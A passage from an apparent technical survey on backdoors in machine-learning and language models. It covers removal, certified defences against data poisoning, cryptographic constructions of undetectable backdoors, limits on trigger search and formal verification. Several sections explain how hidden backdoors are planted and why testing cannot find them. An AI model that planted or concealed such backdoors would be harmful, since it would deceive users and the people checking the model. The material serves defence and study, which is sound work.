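The original backdoor survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types. If both were place names, for example, or both were languages, it was always weakened or erased, even before the second step. Planting several backdoors together also made them more resistant, and the defender's new backdoor then erased only about 36% of them. Even when the researchers knew one of the attacker's triggers and removed that backdoor directly, the others still worked at least 5% of the time in eight of 60 tests.

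These results are much better than those from TrojAI's language-model round, but the attacks were probably easier to remove. All of them were in one model of moderate size, and the attacker did not try to design a backdoor to survive this defence.

### Why a successful repair proves little about an unknown trigger

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) states the goal of removal precisely. If *θ* stands for the backdoored model's weights, *θ*′ for the repaired ones and *τ*(*x*) for the prompt *x* with the trigger added, the repaired model should satisfy

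$$p_{\theta'}(\,\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx p_{\theta}(\,\cdot\mid x)$$

The repaired model should answer a prompt with the trigger as the unrepaired model answers the same prompt without it. The paper assumes that the defender knows the trigger, *τ*, and so can check this. A buyer normally doesn't know *τ*, so they have no triggered inputs to test. They can measure how much the repair reduced accuracy, but not the attack success rate.

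Every success rate in this section comes from researchers who knew the trigger, usually because they had planted it. A buyer who applies these results to another model has to assume that its unknown backdoor will respond to the repair in the same way. This assumption may be wrong, since fine-pruning completely removed one group's sunglasses backdoor but barely affected another group's patch backdoor.

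A buyer who plants a dummy backdoor and then removes it can confirm that the dummy is gone. The attacker's backdoor may still be there, because its removal depends partly on the type of trigger, which the buyer doesn't know. The buyer could plant dummies of several types, but would still have to guess which types to include. A model can also contain more than one backdoor, so finding and removing one doesn't rule out others.

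A repaired model may still detect the trigger internally even when it behaves normally. Huang and colleagues examined the layers of one repaired agent as it processed an input containing the original trigger. The agent's response was harmless, but some of its middle layers still showed signs of detecting the trigger. Nobody knows whether later fine-tuning could turn such signs back into a working backdoor.

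Reese and colleagues likewise warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean. They suggest combining model correction with a filter that rejects suspicious inputs, so that a trigger would have to survive the repair and get past the filter.

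## Guarantees against a limited number of poisoned examples

A developer who controls training can get a certificate, which here means a proof that the model's answer to a particular input would be the same whatever an attacker did to at most *r* training examples. This is stronger than a measured success rate because it covers every attack within that limit. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the target behaviour.

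### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into *k* parts and trains a separate model on each. All *k* models vote on how to classify a picture, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part using a hash function that adds up the picture's pixel values, divides the sum by *k* and uses the remainder. Other functions would also work, as long as an example's part depends only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in rotation, one inserted example would push every later one into a different part and could change most of the models. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part and fix the random settings, so that the same part always produces the same model.

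Suppose an attacker inserts one example. It ends up in one part, and the other *k* − 1 parts are exactly as they were, so their models vote as before. The model trained on the changed part might now vote for anything. Deleting an example also changes only one part. So *r* insertions and deletions change at most *r* votes. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner *c* to a rival *c′*, which narrows the gap between them by two. If *n* is the number of votes for each class, the answer stays the same for up to

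$$r=\min_{c'\neq c}\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-n_{c'}-t_{c'}}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changes, where *t* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie against that rival, and 1 if it would lose.

For example, 150 of 250 models vote "stop sign", 60 vote "speed limit" and the rest vote for other signs. After 45 changes, the two leading classes could have 105 votes each. If ties go to "stop sign", the answer withstands 45 changes. Otherwise it withstands 44, because "stop sign" would still lead by at least 106 votes to 104.

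Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in another part. The same vote is therefore guaranteed to withstand only 22 altered examples.

The developer doesn't need clean data for the guarantee to hold. If the training set is already poisoned but the attacker made no more than 45 changes, the clean set would have produced the same answer. Beyond 45 changes there is no guarantee. A wide margin isn't evidence of clean data, because an attacker who poisoned all 250 parts heavily enough could win all 250 votes and give the attacker's answer the largest possible certificate.

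*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, where the input contains a trigger, assuming that the trigger doesn't work on models trained without poison. But the margin has to come from the votes on the triggered picture, because a wide margin on the clean version guarantees nothing about the triggered one.

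### How much poison the vote withstands

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with a guarantee against a given number of changes. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training.

| Data | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
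|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A vote among *k* models can withstand at most *k*/2 changes to the training set, so a large guarantee requires many models. But the training set is divided among the models, so adding more leaves each with fewer examples to learn from. When MNIST is split into 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 digits, and the vote is still usually right because digits are easy to classify. When CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts, each model trains on about 50 photographs, and the vote is wrong more than half the time.

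The CIFAR-10 guarantee is too weak to stop known attacks. It covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set, while Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack altered 75 pictures, which counts as 150 changes. The guarantee also greatly reduces accuracy. The vote classified 70% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 92% to 93% for the networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

Levine and Feizi get much larger guarantees if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the training data. On CIFAR-10, this version withstood 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89.02%. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that also add a trigger to the training pictures.

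Training takes fairly little compute because each example goes to only one model. At the reported speeds, one graphics card would train the 50 CIFAR-10 models in about 75 minutes and the 3,000 MNIST models in about 13.5 hours. The larger computational burden is at prediction time, because every prediction requires running all the models.

DARPA's GARD programme helped to pay for this work. Levine and Feizi's acknowledgements include HR001119S0026, the number of GARD's call for proposals.

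### Getting more from the same votes

Later methods improve the guarantee by counting the votes more carefully. On CIFAR-10, the original method has a certified accuracy of just over 46% against 10 poisoned examples and about 34% against 20, according to *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022). The paper's own method makes smaller parts and gives each part to *d* models, with *k* × *d* models in total. One poisoned example can still affect only 1/*k* of the votes, but some of those votes may already be for the rival. If an example reaches two models and one already votes for the rival, the attacker can gain only one vote. This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, but required *d* times as many models.

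In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round of voting between the two leading classes. In the traffic-sign example, 40 models voted for neither "stop sign" nor "speed limit". If 30 of them prefer "stop sign" of the two, the second round ends 180 to 70, and overturning it takes ten more changes than before. An attacker could instead change which classes reach the second round, so the certificate is the smaller of the two rounds' limits.

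The run-off improved the method of Wang, Levine and Feizi by up to 4.79 points on MNIST and 4.73 on CIFAR-10. Rezaei and colleagues also report gains of 12 to 27 points over the previous best results, but for a version that uses extra computation to train better models. The run-off contributed less than four points to that version.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate predictions need *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only a number of poisoned ones proportional to *N*/*n*. Simple voting already comes close to this limit. Splitting the training set into parts of *n* examples and training a model on each gives *N*/*n* models, whose majority vote can withstand up to *N*/(2*n*) poisoned examples. The paper proves the conjecture only in certain cases. If it holds generally, large improvements will have to come from models that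 learn from fewer examples, rather than from better ways of counting votes.

### Adding noise to the training data

A different certificate limits how visible the trigger is. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, add random noise to every training picture, train a model on the result, and repeat this up to 1,000 times with fresh noise. The noise for each pixel comes from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The finished models then vote. (Each model also adds its own fixed noise to the picture it classifies, because it has only ever seen noisy pictures.)

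This is called randomised smoothing. If the trigger is faint compared with the noise, noisy copies of the training set look statistically almost the same with and without it, so training produces almost the same mix of models. If an attacker adds a trigger *δ* to *r* pictures, the answer is guaranteed to be unaffected when

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt r}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

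The left side is the size of the trigger, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. On the right, *p*<sub>A</sub> is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote and *p*<sub>B</sub> is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With *σ* = 0.2, *p*<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the right side is 0.256/√*r*, so the guarantee covers a trigger of size 0.1 in up to six pictures.

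Such a trigger is very faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a size of 0.1 means changing one grey pixel by a tenth of the full range. A white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background has a size of 10. The certificate reaches only about 1.2 even with *σ* = 0.5, one poisoned picture and a unanimous vote of 1,000 models, because a finite number of votes only estimates the true shares. Stickers like the one in *BadNets* are therefore much too large for the guarantee to cover.

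The guarantee also doesn't cover changed labels, because it compares the poisoned training set with one that has the triggers removed but the attacker's labels still in place. Since the method relies on random noise, each certificate has some chance of being wrong, which the researchers set at 0.1%.

Weber and colleagues tested triggers of size 0.1 on pictures that had fooled an ordinarily trained model. The certified accuracy was 23% to 25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 9% to 16% on ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Including correct votes without a proof, accuracy was about 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Activation clustering, which offers no guarantee, was more accurate on MNIST (57% to 64%) but less accurate on CIFAR-10 (27% to 31%).

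The noise lowered accuracy on clean pictures by less than four percentage points. To make 1,000 rounds of training practical, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 60 MNIST pictures or 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.1% of each training set. The certificate covers those pictures but not the data used to pretrain the networks.

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, the researchers could calculate the vote exactly without training any models. This gave a certified accuracy of 33% to 42% on a dataset of spam emails, but under 2% on pictures.

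Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the defender has to control the training and know upper limits on the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. A developer who scrapes data from the web cannot know either limit.

### What it would take to withstand 250 documents

Each inserted document can narrow the gap in a vote by two, so withstanding the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment takes a margin of

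$$2\times 250=500\text{ votes},$$

or 501 if the winner loses ties. The margin can't exceed the number of models, so the developer needs at least 500 separately trained models, all of which agree. If the winner typically gets 80% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the margin is 70% of the models, and the developer needs about 715.

If the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in that experiment were divided among 500 models, each would get 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 1/500 the size of the original. A developer could train larger models on the same text, but each would train on only 0.2% of it, and all 500 would have to run for every token of an answer.

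The proof is also very pessimistic, because it assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, even 100 were not enough. If a hash function spread 250 poisoned documents over 500 parts, most parts would contain one or none. Voting may therefore protect against far more poisoned documents than the proof guarantees.

### Certificates for fine-tuned language models

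The first certificates for text covered tasks such as classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to text generation. A model chooses each token based on the tokens before it, so changing an early token can alter the rest of the answer. In the paper's main method, the models vote on one token at a time and all continue from the winning token. A passage has the same guarantee as its least secure token.

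Preventing a particular harmful change to an answer is easier than preventing every change. If the winning answer has 150 votes and the runner-up has 60, an attacker might change the winner by moving 45 votes, but would have to move at least 75 to make an answer with no votes win.

In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request. Each copy trained on 100 of the 50,000 examples. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to change the vote to a different valid tool, close to the maximum of 250. The vote was right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running the copies one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster,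 but reduced accuracy to 54% and the typical guarantee to 163 changes.

The guarantees were much smaller for preference data, which Ghitu and Wicker divided among only 20 models. If an attacker changed one preference pair, simple voting guaranteed the same first token for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine changed pairs, simple voting guaranteed it for 10% to 46% of prompts, and a run-off for 42% to 62%. On average, simple voting guaranteed about six unchanged tokens against one change and at most half a token against nine.

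Voting also worked against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention certain names, such as Tesla. The attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.73% against the vote. This is weak evidence about stronger backdoors, because a response that each model gives less than half the time will usually lose a vote, but one that nearly every model gives will win it.

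Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Their certificates also cover only data used after pretraining, whereas the 250 documents were in the pretraining data. All 500 copies in their largest test came from the same pretrained model. If that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.

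## Whether a finished model can be proven free of backdoors

Voting certificates help a developer who controls the training. Someone who receives a finished model needs a proof about the model itself, and "this model has no backdoor" is too vague to prove. A precise claim would be that every trigger *τ* in a stated set satisfies

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[f(\tau(x))\in B\big]\le\alpha$$

Here *f* is the model, *D* is the source of ordinary inputs, *τ*(*x*) is an input with the trigger added, *B* is the target behaviour, and *α* is the highest attack success rate the user will tolerate. For a traffic-sign classifier, the set of triggers might be all patches up to five pixels wide, *D* might be photographs of stop signs, *B* the answer "speed limit", and *α* 10%.

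A proof that a model has no backdoor applies only to the triggers and target behaviour it specifies. A proof about small patches doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a sepia filter. But if the set of triggers is too broad, the claim is false for every good model, because a patch that covers a whole road sign could be a picture of a speed-limit sign, which the model should recognise as one. The target behaviour is easy to define for a classifier but hard to define for a chatbot that might write subtly insecure code. A model with a natural trojan could also fail even though nobody tampered with it, because the claim doesn't depend on intent.

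### Why testing can't supply the proof

In Microsoft's tests on Llama models, the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments was five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, the number of possible five-token triggers is

$$128{,}000^5\approx 3.4\times 10^{25}.$$

A tester who tried a million five-token sequences per second would need about a trillion years to try them all. If three of the five tokens were enough to activate the backdoor, as they usually were in Llama, the search would take about 66 years at the same speed. It would still miss every trigger that is a topic, a writing style or the length of the input.

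Testing a model on random inputs can limit how often it is likely to misbehave, but cannot prove that it has no backdoor. If *n* random prompts produce no bad behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of ordinary prompts would. After a million clean results, that limit is about three in a million, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is much rarer.

### A backdoor that no amount of testing can find

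Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that choosing test inputs cleverly does not make some backdoors easier to find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

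They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. (An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.) If *A* is a detector that outputs 1 for "backdoored", *h* is the honest model and *h̃* is the backdoored one, the condition is

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \text{a negligible amount.}$$

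Undetectability is "black-box" if the condition holds for detectors that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and "white-box" if it also holds for detectors that can read every weight. In either case, an efficient certifier with the same access would approve the backdoored model almost exactly as often as the honestly trained one.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The backdoored model treats one part of its input, *σ*, as a possible signature on the rest, which consists of the content *w* and a bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants:

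$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature, so the model gives the same answer as a model without the backdoor. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a valid signature. Seeing the attacker's signatures doesn't help the tester forge new ones, because each is valid for only one message. Trigger inversion fails because it looks for a single change that works on many inputs, while this backdoor needs a different signature for each message.

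This construction works for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even someone who has the weights can't efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. But Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that this person may notice that part of the network checks signatures, so the proof rules out detecting the backdoor by testing the model but not by inspecting it.

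Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it still computes the same function but its weights never change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A buyer who fine-tuned this network would, however, notice that the training had no effect.

### When the inspector can read the weights

The white-box results cover far fewer models. The main one concerns random Fourier features, an older method for training a network with one hidden layer:

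$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the numbers *g* and *b* at random, and training adjusts only the output weights *w*. In the backdoored version, the trainer uses the right algorithm and the right data but draws *g* from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every *g*ᵢ·*x* by almost exactly half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

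Without the key, *g* looks like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient detector could also solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. That problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a simple type common in modern networks. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means detecting a faint pattern in only a few of the many coordinates of noisy data.

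In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the first of these with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models. They did not reproduce the proof of hardness, and passing a set of tests is much weaker evidence than a proof about all efficient tests.

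The theorems in the 2022 paper show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, backdoors in classifiers can be impossible to detect by querying the model alone. For detectors that read the weights, the theorems cover just two kinds of network, both with a random first layer that is never trained, so the paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad. Training normally adjusts every layer of a practical network, which might destroy the hidden pattern. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable with methods such as spectral signatures.

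A further problem with the random Fourier features result is that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, as *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports. So although the backdoor is hidden, it gives the attacker no advantage over an outsider who attacks the model directly.

### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

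Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction works for deep networks and gives the attacker a real advantage. It is also harder to detect, because the clean and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing time could do only slightly better than guessing. But the first layer must again be random and untrained, and must compress its input. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

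Unlike an ordinary trigger, the key changes the input a lot but leaves the output almost unchanged. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network represented an ankle boot and its altered version as much more alike than two ordinary ankle boots. This might let an attacker fool a system that decides whether two pictures match, but it doesn't by itself let the attacker choose a classifier's answer.

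*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those people download. The attacker starts with a trained image classifier, makes a sparse change to its final layers and hides the change with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing at telling the backdoored models from clean ones. The paper proves that no efficient detector can do much better, assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard.

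The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added to its weights, rather than with the clean model as released. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this is fair because the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector shouldn't reject it. But a repository could reasonably reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and this rule would cause few false alarms if honest developers rarely add such noise. A buyer with the original weights could also compare the two files. The proof therefore rules out perfect detectors that never reject a harmless model, but a detector that sometimes rejects one could still be useful.

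Another approach extends white-box undetectability to a wide class of neural networks and to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical and point out that even the "honest" models in them must contain scrambled circuits. *Unelicitable* backdoors, built into a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) by writing cryptographic operations into its weights, offer a weaker guarantee. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient search can find an input that triggers them, even with access to the weights, but they are not fully undetectable to someone who examines those weights.

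### Why poisoned labels can't hide a cryptographic secret

All these constructions require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labelled data is more limited, because the model has to learn from examples which inputs count as triggered. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot implant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn.

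Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, an input counted as triggered if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's models learned to apply this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models partly memorised their training examples, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new ones.

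The theorem helps a defender who already has many triggered examples, which a buyer usually doesn't. In another experiment, Kaneko used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method, to generate inputs, which the defender then labelled by running the backdoored model on them. This worked reliably when the trigger consisted of up to eight phrases that all had to be present, but mostly failed with ten. The search was also given the attacker's exact response as its target, which a buyer wouldn't know. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule and doesn't provide a way to prove that a model has none.

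### A game between attacker and defender

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs *D* and an original function *f* from a given class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from *D*.
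3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to decide which it is.

The defender gets a full description of the function but no clean copy for comparison. The attacker has to choose the original function before learning the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already gave an odd answer on the trigger and "plant a backdoor" by correcting that answer. The defender would then have no way to tell the original from the altered version.

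If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension of a class of functions, VC(ℱ), measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible combination. The defender collects a small sample of the suspect function's own answers, learns from them what the answer to the current input should be, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender rejects the input. This works because a small sample probably contains none of the answers that the attacker changed.

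According to the proof sketch, the chance of a wrong decision is at most about 15 × VC(ℱ) × *ε*. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, this bound is 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a billion, the bound is below 50%, the error rate of guessing, only if the backdoor changes fewer than about one answer in 30 billion.

The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues also prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. For some classes, such as decision trees, defending is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, an answer reached after 30 questions applies to only about one input in a billion. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs therefore needs a long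 path through either the original tree or the altered one, and ordinary inputs rarely follow long paths in the original. The defender only has to count the questions and reject an input that needs too many.

The negative result concerns circuits of polynomial size, which include essentially any practical computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then for every efficient defender there is an attacker in this class against whom the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing. The attacker starts with a scrambled program whose answers look random, then supplies another scrambled version with one answer changed.

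Neural networks can represent such programs, so no efficient method can defend all neural networks. But the attacker in the proof chooses an original function designed to be unreadable. A network trained to recognise traffic signs might have enough structure for a defence to work. The theorem doesn't settle this, and Christiano and colleagues don't prove that trained networks belong to one of the classes defenders can protect. Their game also picks the trigger at random, whereas real attackers choose their own.

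### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The approach derives from an older method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds numbers modulo *n* gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of using it to compute *x* + *y* directly, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with many values of *u*, the most common final result is therefore almost certainly correct, even though the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

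A backdoored model is accurate on most inputs but wrong on those the attacker chose. If the correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can estimate the answer at a suspicious input *x*\* without running the model on it. They run the model on two other points on a straight line through *x*\* and extend the line to estimate the answer there. They choose the points so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, which the attacker can't have corrupted very often. Repeating the procedure and taking the median removes the occasional bad estimate.

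This provably limits an attacker's influence on any input, without labelled data or access to the weights. However, extending a line magnifies errors. With *n* input variables, the basic version guarantees a result within *δ* only if the model's error on most inputs is at most *δ*/(20*n*). For 100 variables, the model has to be 2,000 times as accurate as the corrected answer. A second version works with a much less accurate model, but assumes that the noise in the real data is not malicious.

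Similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a polynomial. For "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, the defender can build an entire clean model. These guarantees hold even if the original model is untrusted, but only for certain tasks and distributions of inputs. For example, the method for linear functions assumes inputs spread evenly over a convex region. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or answering questions in English meets any such condition. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

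Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a simpler way to remove a backdoor without detecting it in their 2022 paper. The defender adds random noise to an input and averages the model's answers. This works against triggers that are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can use a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one.

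### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification means trying to prove a claim about a particular network by calculation. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) uses it to try to prove that a network has no triggers that meet a stated constraint, such as a maximum size. The method, abstract interpretation, lets the pixels under a possible patch take any value and calculates, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that is certain to include all its possible outputs. If no values within the final ranges give the target class the highest score, no patch in that position works.

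The ranges are usually wider than necessary. For example, if one neuron outputs *a*, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and another outputs −*a*, their sum is always 0, but adding their ranges separately gives −1 to 1. This excess tends to build up from layer to layer until the final ranges are too wide to prove anything, so the approach works best on small networks. A proof may fail because of a backdoor or because the ranges are too loose, so the program then searches for an actual trigger.

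The number of cases also grows quickly with image size and the number of classes. A 3×3-pixel patch fits in 676 positions on a 28×28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, which makes 6,760 combinations of position and target class for the 10 digits. On a 224×224-pixel photograph it fits in 49,284 positions, and with 1,000 classes there are about 49 million combinations.

Real backdoors sometimes fail, so the method also needs statistics. A trigger that works on 90% of images would work on every image in a random set of ten about 35% of the time. If the program proves that no permitted trigger works on all ten, such a trigger might still exist and have failed on at least one of them. If the program proves the same for ten separate sets of ten images, the chance that such a trigger failed at least once in every set is about 1.4%. The result covers every permitted patch, but it holds only statistically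 across images, and it doesn't exclude triggers with a lower success rate.

This is the closest existing match to the precise claim about triggers, inputs and target behaviour, but it applies to image patches. A language model has billions of weights, and its triggers may not have a size that a verifier could limit.

### Certifying how somebody made the model

If nobody can certify the finished weights, the alternative is to certify the process that produced them. The table compares three forms of evidence.

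| Evidence | What it establishes | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | The file is the one that the signer approved | Any backdoor planted before signing |
| Proof of the training computation | The trainer ran a stated algorithm on stated data | Poisoned examples in that data, or tampered random numbers if the proof doesn't cover them |
| Audited training | An independent party checked records of the data, code and access | Anything the auditor missed or could not recognise |

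Signing a model takes little effort and lets users check whether someone has replaced the file, but a dishonest developer can also sign a backdoored model.

A company could go further and prove that it carried out the training computation correctly, using cryptographic methods that spare the client from repeating the calculation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that such a proof would not stop their backdoor in random Fourier features, because that trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The client could supply them, the trainer could prove that they came from the right distribution, or several servers could generate them jointly, provided that at least one server is honest.

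These proofs take considerably more computation than the training itself. They also suit only a client who can specify the algorithm and data and needs somebody else's computers, not one who hires a company for its expertise and leaves those choices to it. A proof that a model was trained on a particular dataset would also be just as valid if the dataset contained Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents.

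Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their undetectable backdoor to prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals the key, and anyone can check with two queries that it has the expected effect on the model. Nobody else could feasibly have produced such a key. The proof works only by showing that the trainer put a backdoor in the model.

Audits are less rigorous but more practical. An auditor can keep the data, the code and intermediate copies of the model, then repeat parts of the training to see whether the results match. If someone later discovers a backdoor, these records may show when it entered and which other models are affected. But poisoned data is as hard for an auditor to detect as it is for the developer.

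Official guidance also concentrates on precautions. NIST's voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, updated in 2025, classifies backdoor attacks and describes mitigations such as cleaning training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models, but it sets no test for showing that a model is free of backdoors. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the manipulation of training data or pretrained components. A provider can meet that requirement without proving that its model has no backdoor.
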